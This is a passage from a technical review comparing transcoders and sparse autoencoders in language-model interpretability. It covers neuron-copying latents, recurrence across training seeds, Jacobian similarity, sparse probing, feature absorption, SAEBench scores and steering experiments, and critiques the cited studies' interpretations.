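| The dictionary | 5.5% (2.1–25.9%) | 7.9% (3.6–31.1%) |
| All activations | 27% (10–46%) | 51% (14–59%) |

In the late layers of a typical transcoder, about one latent in thirteen closely resembles a neuron, but those latents account for half of all activations. These latents' share of activations is higher in late layers than in early ones for 11 of the 13 transcoders. The exceptions are the transcoders for Qwen 3 1.7B, where it falls from 26% to 14%, and Gemma 2 2B, where it falls from 43% to 35%.

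Shabalin and Piotrowski also report higher figures, such as 83% of activations for Gemma 3 27B. That figure is for a single layer, two thirds of the way through the model, at a threshold of 0.6. The same transcoder averages 55% over late layers at a threshold of 0.7.

Ye and colleagues earlier found that most transcoder latents have no similar neuron, and suggested that transcoders might be learning features the model does not have. The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues counted latents, while the other result is based mostly on counts of activations.

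Neuron features do not behave exactly like their neurons either. In Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the same contexts, which could make it easier to interpret than the neuron.

### Retraining from another random start

If a latent reflects something the MLP computes, a second training run should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with k = 64 on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as recurring if a single latent in the other run matched it with cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. Neuron features here use the same threshold.

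| Width | Recurring latents | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Recurring latents that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8k | 30% | 30% | 7.6k (78%) |
| 65k | 13.0k | 20% | 25% | 9.6k (74%) |
| 131k | 16.5k | 13% | 22% | 11.1k (67%) |
| 262k | 20.4k | 8% | 20% | 12.6k (62%) |
| 1M | 22.0k | 2% | 14% | 10.5k (48%) |

In the transcoder with a width of 262k, 20.4 thousand latents recur in a second training run, and 12.6 thousand of them are neuron features. Almost nine in ten neuron features recur, compared with about 3% of the other latents. Latents that don't recur account for four fifths of this transcoder's activations. This is evidence against the idea that imitating the MLP forces a transcoder to find one definite set of units.

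Shabalin and Piotrowski also conclude that widening a transcoder does little to uncover new stable latents, because a dictionary 32 times as wide has only about twice as many that recur. But as width increases, the number of recurring neuron features levels off and then falls, while the number of other recurring latents grows from 2,200 to 11,500. Wider transcoders therefore seem to find more repeatable structure beyond single neurons, though they need many more latents to do it.

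Shabalin and Piotrowski's claim that only neuron features recur is a fair approximation for their TopK transcoders but wrong for a JumpReLU transcoder with a width of 262k and an L0 of about 30. That transcoder had 67 thousand recurring latents and only 13 thousand neuron features, so at least 54 thousand latents recurred without closely matching any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't explain these latents and leave them to future work.

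The training recipe may explain much of the difference. In the TopK transcoders of width 262k, the encoder vectors of latents that weren't neuron features still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting vectors. If two latents in different runs each keep that much of their own starting vector but otherwise learn the same direction, their cosine will be 1 − 0.48² = 0.77, only a little above the threshold. If each keeps a cosine of 0.55 or more with its starting vector, they can't reach the threshold. Almost nothing of the starting vector remained in neuron features, or in most live latents of a JumpReLU transcoder whose encoder vectors started at the same length.

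Training was also fairly short, at about 490 million tokens for up to a million latents. Some of the latents that did not recur may have been undertrained rather than arbitrary. Training one of these pairs for ten times as long would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The same test on an SAE

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test on two MLP-output SAEs for the same layer, with the same width of 262k, k = 64 and similar training settings. An SAE's encoder reads the MLP's output, so they compared both its encoder and its decoder with the neurons' output vectors. They also lowered the threshold for a neuron feature to 0.5.

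| | Transcoder | MLP-output SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for recurring | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Latents that recur | 7.8% | 4.81% |
| Threshold for a neuron feature | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Neuron features, share of dictionary | 5.4% | 4.39% |
| Neuron features, share of activations | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Recurring latents that are neuron features | 62% | 76% |
| Neuron features that recur | 89% | 83% |

Only the recurrence rates use the same threshold for the transcoder and the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder does better on this measure, with about 1.6 times as many recurring latents. This fits the idea that its training objective constrains the latents more, but there is only one pair of runs of each kind, and both rates are low.

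The figures for neuron features aren't directly comparable. The SAE's threshold of 0.5 admits latents that 0.7 would exclude, so the 76% and 62% don't show that SAEs depend more on neurons. Raising the SAE's threshold to 0.7 could only lower its first two neuron-feature shares and the 76%. The SAE result does show that latents copy neurons, and recur mainly where they do so, in SAEs as well as in transcoders.

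Other studies of SAEs report much higher recurrence. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They also used a threshold of 0.7 on both encoder and decoder, and trained the Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens. Overlap fell with greater width or k and rose with longer training.

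The share of latents that recur across seeds can depend heavily on k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three residual SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70M at each of several values of k. About 64% of latents recurred in both other runs at k = 64, but only 3% did at k = 256. They matched latents by their decoders only, which is a looser test than matching encoders as well.

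The sparsity method matters too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also compared SAEs by their decoders, using residual SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2.

| SAE | L0 | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% of other runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
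| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

JumpReLU gives more repeatable latents than TopK here, as it did for the transcoders. A transcoder's recurrence rate is therefore comparable with an SAE's from another study only if width, k, sparsity method and amount of training all match. The pairs from Gemma 3 4B come closest to a fair comparison.

### What it means when a latent doesn't recur

A latent that doesn't recur across training runs can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose describe one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 on detection, although its assigned counterpart in the other run was almost unrelated to it. On average, though, latents shared by more of the nine runs had higher scores.

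Gerasimov and colleagues also found higher detection scores for stable latents. But SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could get high scores too, even though few of their latents recurred across training runs, so retraining reveals a kind of failure that these scores don't show.

However, they offer a milder interpretation of instability, that two runs might find the same region of activation space but describe it with different axes. In their SAEs of GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane. SAE latents for those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the others nearly always did.

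This could mean that some of the transcoders' unstable latents still describe the MLP, although the evidence so far comes from residual SAEs. It is less helpful for interpreting latents one at a time, because if another seed would have divided the same region differently, the particular concepts found depend partly on the seed. Removing unstable latents also hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for how rarely they fire.

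### Matching how the MLP responds

Neuron features also dominate the Jacobian test, which checks whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input the same way the MLP does. Suppose the MLP outputs 2x and a latent outputs ReLU(4x − 2). At x = 1 both give 2, so the reconstruction is perfect. At x = 1.1 the MLP gives 2.2 and the latent gives 2.4.

Each active latent adds its own term to the transcoder's Jacobian, so different groups of latents can be scored separately. Neuron features accounted for nearly all of the similarity to the MLP at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski found much the same in the late layers of six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, for models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, in the same number as the active latents, gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

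The test somewhat favours neurons. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a strongly active neuron matches one of those terms almost automatically. A latent that summarises what thirty neurons do together on real text has no such advantage. The comparison also gives equal weight to every input direction, including those in which real activations hardly vary, where a wrong slope would rarely matter. Weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it would be fairer. Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined only very small changes to the input, so comparing outputs after realistic changes would be another improvement.

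Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the strong functional argument that training on the MLP's output makes most latents faithful to how the MLP computes that output.

### Were the neurons already readable?

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the sort evaluation to compare neurons with transcoder latents from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, showing the judge ten example passages for each unit. Neurons scored about as well as the latents on the strongest passages but worse on passages from the whole range. With 500 trials per setting, differences of four or five points could be chance, so the tie on the strongest passages is approximate.

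The tie suggests that transcoders' reputation for interpretability comes partly from neurons that were already readable. For a latent active in a late layer, the examples that activate it most strongly are often the ones that most strongly activate a particular neuron.

How much this inflates the published scores depends on how the latents were sampled. Most of the automated comparisons draw latents uniformly from the dictionary, where neuron features are a small minority. In Pythia-160M, where plain transcoders led SAEs by about ten points, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and each dictionary has at least 32,768 latents. If one latent copied each neuron, the copies would make up at most about 9% of the dictionary. Even if they scored 20 points higher than the other latents, they would raise the average by less than 2 points. They could affect the average far more if latents were weighted by activation.

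Copied neurons are an even weaker explanation for a gap between transcoders and SAEs, because SAEs contain them too. In blind ratings by Ye and colleagues, the rater could make sense of nearly twice as many transcoder latents as ordinary neurons, so the transcoder must have improved on the neurons, if only by leaving out their weaker activations.

Researchers could measure how much neurons contribute to the transcoder's higher interpretability scores by comparing a matched transcoder and SAE, scoring latents that match a neuron separately from those that don't. If the transcoder still scored higher on the latents that match no neuron, they could rule out neuron copying as the cause.

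### Neurons as a baseline

Circuit analysis also supports comparing every dictionary with plain neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like". To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and checked whether the model still scored the right verb above the wrong one. They also removed the circuit to see whether that gap disappeared.

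About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, matching SAE latents. Earlier work had made neurons look much worse by using the coordinates of the MLP's output as the baseline. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger. The coordinates have no special status, because the nonlinearity acts on the neurons inside the MLP. A better method of estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap.

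Arora and colleagues argue that new dictionary methods should be compared with neurons, which need no training and reproduce the MLP exactly when all of them are kept. This seems reasonable, but they compared neurons with SAEs rather than transcoders, and their result concerns how many units a circuit needs. A small circuit can still be hard to read. When they traced how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

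The baseline matters most when a dictionary is barely wider than the MLP. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs, have over 130,000 neurons in one layer. A transcoder with 262,000 latents could barely give each neuron one latent per sign. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one on such a layer in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, it represented only 26% of the neurons. They advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the MLP, which in practice rules out transcoders for such models.

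### Latents that separate a neuron's meanings

The main reply on behalf of transcoders is that some latents do what people wanted from them, which is to pull apart meanings that neurons mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski give an example from Gemma 3 4B as it translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons at layer 22 are active:

- neuron 5039, which fires on "red" but also on "transparent"
- neuron 7405, which fires on many colour words and on "color" itself
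- neuron 10102, which fires on similar-sounding tokens such as "red", "ted" and "teddy"

One TopK transcoder has two latents whose strongest examples all contain the token "red". Neither latent is close enough to any single neuron to count as a neuron feature. The decoder of one is roughly 0.68 times neuron 5039's output vector plus 0.38 times neuron 7405's, with smaller amounts of two others. This combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. None of these neurons represents "red" by itself. But if a latent's encoder adds up the inputs to which such neurons respond and its threshold is high enough, "red" can activate the latent while "transparent" and "blue" do not.

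By contrast, the circuit for the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder at the same layer contained only neuron features, and one of them mixed "red" with "transparent" just as neuron 5039 does. Whether a transcoder separates the two meanings can therefore depend on how it was trained. In another test from the same study, transcoder latents picked out specific word pairs that single neurons almost never isolated.

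Such combinations appear to be common. In a TopK transcoder with k = 32, when a latent fired, the neuron closest to it was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was in this group 77% of the time. Many latents that don't meet the threshold for a neuron feature still seem to fire along with a few neurons.

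Transcoders may not be the only way to find these meanings, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski grouped the strong activations of 50 neurons, first by which transcoder latent fired and then by running k-means, a standard clustering method, on the other neurons' activations. Claude Sonnet could tell the transcoder groups apart 94% of the time and the k-means groups 93% of the time.

A latent that aligns less closely with neurons may still be important. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the part of layer 18's output used for addition. Of these, 63 closely matched known addition neurons and 24 did not. Removing the 63 lowered the model's accuracy from 94% to 75%, while removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 31%. Unless the two experiments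 differed in some other way, the 24 do contribute to addition, but their effect is noticeable only when the other 63 are also removed.

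## Performance on probing and other tasks

People want interpretable latents mainly for practical uses, such as detecting a topic, removing an unwanted association or steering the model's writing. If transcoder latents are more interpretable than SAE latents, they might also do better at these tasks. Three studies compare the two directly on such tasks, and others test one kind alone or compare it with neurons.

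### Sparse probing and feature absorption

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can predict a labelled concept. If the concept is French text, the tester runs French and other passages through the model, averages each latent's activation within each group, and ranks the latents by the difference between the two averages. A latent that averages 4.0 on French and 0.1 on the rest has a difference of 3.9, so it ranks above one that averages 1.2 and 0.9, a difference of 0.3. The tester keeps the top K latents, sometimes only one, trains a logistic regression on their activations, and measures how well it classifies new passages.

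Sparsity encourages a fault called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But if the "lion" latent also writes the "starts with L" direction, the general latent can stay inactive, which reduces the number of active latents by one. The general latent then fires on words that start with L, except "lion", and a rater who saw only its strongest examples would probably miss the exception.

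The absorption test in SAEBench uses the first letters of words. Testers find the model's direction for a letter with a separate classifier, then compute

absorption = A / (A + M)

M is the contribution of the letter's main latents along that direction, and A is the contribution of the latents that absorb them. If the general latent contributes 1 on "lion" and the "lion" latent contributes 3, absorption is 0.75. The score may not mean quite the same thing for a transcoder, because its encoder and decoder work on different vectors.

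### Results layer by layer

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose ran the probing and absorption tests on their MLP-output SAEs and transcoders, at 18 layers of three models. These are the results for Pythia-160M, in percent. Higher is better for probing and lower is better for absorption.

| Layer | Probing: SAE / transcoder / skip | Absorption: SAE | Absorption: transcoder | Absorption: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
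| 0 | 71.9 / 66.1 / 69.3 | 95.5 ± 5.9 | 54.1 ± 10.5 | 60.3 ± 16.3 |
| 2 | 59.8 / 67.0 / 66.0 | 14.5 ± 14.3 | 47.4 ± 19.2 | 33.5 ± 14.8 |
| 4 | 67.7 / 67.3 / 69.4 | 19.3 ± 18.7 | 62.2 ± 26.2 | 40.5 ± 17.5 |
| 6 | 65.9 / 69.5 / 69.9 | 8.2 ± 15.8 | 15.6 ± 18.9 | 31.3 ± 25.7 |
| 8 | 68.3 / 67.4 / 71.6 | 18.1 ± 16.8 | 82.9 ± 23.6 | 45.1 ± 21.7 |
| 10 | 69.0 / 71.0 / 73.7 | 36.4 ± 28.9 | 30.5 ± 29.9 | 33.9 ± 25.1 |

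On probing in Pythia, the skip transcoder beats the SAE at every layer except the first, by 2.9 points on average. The plain transcoder beats the SAE at three layers and loses at three. In Gemma 2 2B, SAEs lead at all three layers that have both scores, by 0.9 points at layer 10, 4.0 at layer 14 and 3.7 at layer 18. In Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders lead at four of seven layers. Over all 16 comparisons, the skip transcoder leads in nine, and its average lead is about one point. This is small compared with the 12-point change in the Pythia SAEs' score between layers 0 and 2.

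The researchers describe probing performance as similar, with a small advantage for skip transcoders in later layers. This is true of Pythia-160M, but in Gemma the SAE's lead is larger at layers 14 and 18 than at layer 10. In Llama, the SAE performs better at layers 8 and 10 but worse at layer 14.

They also find it surprising that transcoders are competitive at all, since transcoders aren't trained to preserve information. But transcoders have an advantage here because they read the MLP's input, and an MLP-input SAE would be a stronger baseline.

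The absorption scores vary widely between layers. At layer 0 of Llama, the SAE scores 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, while at layer 14 the SAE scores 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. The SAE has less absorption at 11 of the 18 layers and a lower average, 37 against 41. The reported error ranges overlap at all but five layers, of which three favour the skip transcoder and two the SAE. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose list improved absorption among the benefits of transcoders in their contributions, but in their results they describe the two methods as similar and the measurements as noisy, which fits the numbers much better.

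### More SAEBench tests on Gemma 2 2B

Ye and colleagues ran a wider range of SAEBench tests on the two Gemma Scope dictionaries used in their blind ratings, on the MLP's own neurons, and on a randomly initialised MLP.

| Test | MLP-output SAE | Transcoder | Neurons | Random MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
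| Isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | – |
| Causality | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | – |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.004 |

The probing scores are again nearly equal. Even the random MLP reaches 0.798, so most of each score does not come from learned concepts.

The transcoder has less absorption than the SAE, but so does the random MLP, so low absorption alone is not a sign of good latents. A network that never learned a unit for "lion" has nothing that could take over from the general letter unit. The scores are far lower than those of Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, who found 33% for the SAE and 25% for the skip transcoder one layer later in the same model. Their dictionaries were wider and differently trained, and the two papers describe the score slightly differently. Whatever causes the gap affects the score more than the choice between an SAE and a transcoder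 does.

The isolation and causality scores come from RAVEL, a test in which a tester tries to change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's continent, without changing others, such as its capital. Causality measures how often the change succeeds, and isolation measures how often the other attributes stay the same. Changes almost never succeeded with either dictionary, so the SAE's better isolation score means little. An intervention that does nothing also leaves every other attribute intact.

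In the last test, a classifier is trained on data in which two labels are correlated, such as profession and gender. The tester deletes the 20 latents that contribute most to the unwanted label and measures how much of the classifier's lost accuracy returns. The SAE recovers 17% and the transcoder 10%. This is the SAE's clearest advantage, but Ye and colleagues warn that scores on this test can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many latents the tester deletes.

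Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose left out SAEBench's unlearning and concept-erasure tests. Those tests require the latents to contain all the information at a position in the residual stream, and transcoders aren't trained to capture all of it.

### Neurons against transcoders on 113 tasks

A transcoder has many more units than the MLP it approximates, so it should be more likely to contain a unit for any given concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks about sentiment, facts, code, language, toxicity and other topics. The tasks came from Kantamneni and colleagues, who had found that SAEs did no better on them than standard logistic regression.

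The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With a single unit per probe, neurons averaged between 0.84 and 0.88 across the models and transcoder latents between 0.79 and 0.85. Neurons did better in all nine pairings of a model with a transcoder, scoring higher on 70 to 87 of the 113 tasks, while transcoder latents scored higher on 6 to 18. The differences on the remaining tasks were too small to favor either. With 16 units per probe, the neurons' lead shrank to between 0.01 and 0.03. A second table in the paper gives a smaller lead for some models, such as 0.011 instead of 0.040 for Llama 3.1 8B, but neurons still lead on every model.

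One likely reason is that a neuron has a nonzero value on every token, while a latent is usually zero. A single neuron can therefore carry a little information about many concepts, which a probe can use even if no person could.

The result also depends on the test. For Gemma 2 2B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons performed much better than a skip transcoder (0.87 against 0.80) when they used the best layer for each task. Ye and colleagues, who used a different transcoder and only layer 13, found that the transcoder performed better than the neurons.

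### The word-pair test

The few tasks on which transcoders performed best all involved detecting particular word pairs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 common pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors". Half the examples for each pair contained the pair. A quarter had only the first word and a quarter had only the second, so a probe could not succeed by detecting just one of them.

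At the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single transcoder latent had an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.891 for the best single neuron. With eight units each, the scores were 0.996 and 0.991, so neurons may represent word pairs almost as well.

The researchers then looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This text contained the word pair in 75.6% of cases for the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, compared with 0% for neurons.

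A neuron can do well as a probe for a concept even if it mainly represents something else. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on "Medicare", at 3 on "social security", and at no more than 1 on "social" or "security" in other contexts. The probing examples for this word pair never end in "Medicare", so the neuron separates positives from negatives perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But its strongest examples are all about Medicare, so the label "social security" would be wrong about most of what it does. Shabalin and Piotrowski accept that the neurons that won the 113 tasks may also be only correlated with the concepts being probed.

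The word-pair test is good evidence that a transcoder can contain specific latents that the MLP's neurons lack. The test didn't include SAEs, however, and an SAE of the same width might do just as well. Training also makes a large difference. For Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder with a Matryoshka objective matched the pair in 21.7% of cases, while an ordinary TopK transcoder with similar AUC matched it in only 2.6%. Neurons can also do better when there are enough of them. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the roughly 90,000 expert neurons per layer matched the pair in 20.1% of cases.

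### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations during generation to change the text it produces. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compared several kinds of dictionary on eight models of up to about 2 billion parameters. They computed how much more each latent fired on positive sentences than on negative ones, added a multiple of these differences to the latents at every layer, and had the model generate 50 tokens. The score is the average change in a classifier's probability that the text is positive. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each method's strength until it changed the model's output distribution by the same amount.

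| Model | SAE | Transcoder | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.124 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.139 | 0.148 | 0.156 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.146 | 0.155 | 0.162 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.115 | 0.122 | 0.129 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.146 | 0.160 | 0.166 |

The transcoder beats the plain SAE on all eight models, both here and when steering towards truthful answers to multiple-choice questions. But the TopK SAE beats the transcoder on all five models in the table, so whether transcoders come out ahead depends on which SAE they are compared with. On four of those five models, switching from the plain SAE to a TopK SAE helped almost twice as much as switching to a transcoder.

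This transcoder is also unusual in that it seems to predict the whole residual stream after the next layer rather than the output of one MLP. On all eight models, it disturbed the model's predictions less than the TopK SAE did. That is odd because only the transcoder has to predict what attention will bring in from other tokens, so the SAEs may have been poorly trained.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, trained a transcoder to replace one MLP so that steering would do less damage to a model's safety behaviour. Under one steering method, the original Gemma 3 4B complied with 42% of harmful requests, and the version with the transcoder complied with 14%. They trained the transcoder specifically to preserve safety behaviour and did not try the same with an SAE, so the improvement may have little to do with transcoders as such.

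### Does readability predict usefulness?

Wang and colleagues steered with latents from 90 residual SAEs, one latent at a time. They added a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the residual stream while the model followed an instruction. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the latent's concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails on one scores badly overall.

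The rank correlation with interpretability, about 0.30 overall, depended heavily on sparsity.

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Only the first of these correlations is clearly different from zero. Each comes from 15 SAEs spread over three language models, so differences between the models may explain part of it. Still, most comparisons of SAEs with transcoders use an L0 between about 30 and 130, the range where readable latents seem most likely to be useful.

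Keeping only the latents with the largest effect on next-token predictions at least doubled the average steering score on all three models. The claim that the correlation between interpretability and steering then disappears is based on a coefficient of −0.07, but this is the correlation between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from the selection, not its steering score. If selection doubled every SAE's score, the percentage gains would all be equal, and the more interpretable SAEs would still steer better. The result therefore shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection helps.

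Poor labels may also hide useful latents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) assigns concepts to SAE latents using labelled datasets instead of explanations written by a language model. With these labels, steering with SAEs worked much better than an earlier benchmark, AxBench, had suggested, though still not as well as prompting the model. Poor explanations may therefore have caused some of the earlier failures.

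None of this work on labels and selection included transcoders. The nearest thing to a test for transcoders is to compare the readability lead that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found for skip transcoders on each model with the task results. Each figure is the skip transcoder's score minus the SAE's, in percentage points, with the task results averaged over layers.

| Model | Fuzzing | Probing | Absorption (positive is worse) |
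|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | +11.8 | +2.9 | +8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.1 | −2.9 | +1.4 |

The models rank in the same order on fuzzing and probing, as we would expect if more readable latents improved probing. But the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. The plain transcoder on Pythia-160M also counts against the idea, because it has nine tenths of the skip transcoder's lead on fuzzing but only a third of its lead on probing.

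So far, more readable latents have not clearly improved task results. This may be due as much to the tasks as to the latents, because nobody had to understand the latents to do them. Sparse probing selects latents by their statistics on labelled examples, and Kaneko and colleagues steered with a weighted mixture of all the latents. For a fairer test of readability, researchers could give people written explanations of latents from a matched SAE and transcoder, ask them which latents to delete to remove a spurious correlation, and measure how much of the classifier's accuracy returns.
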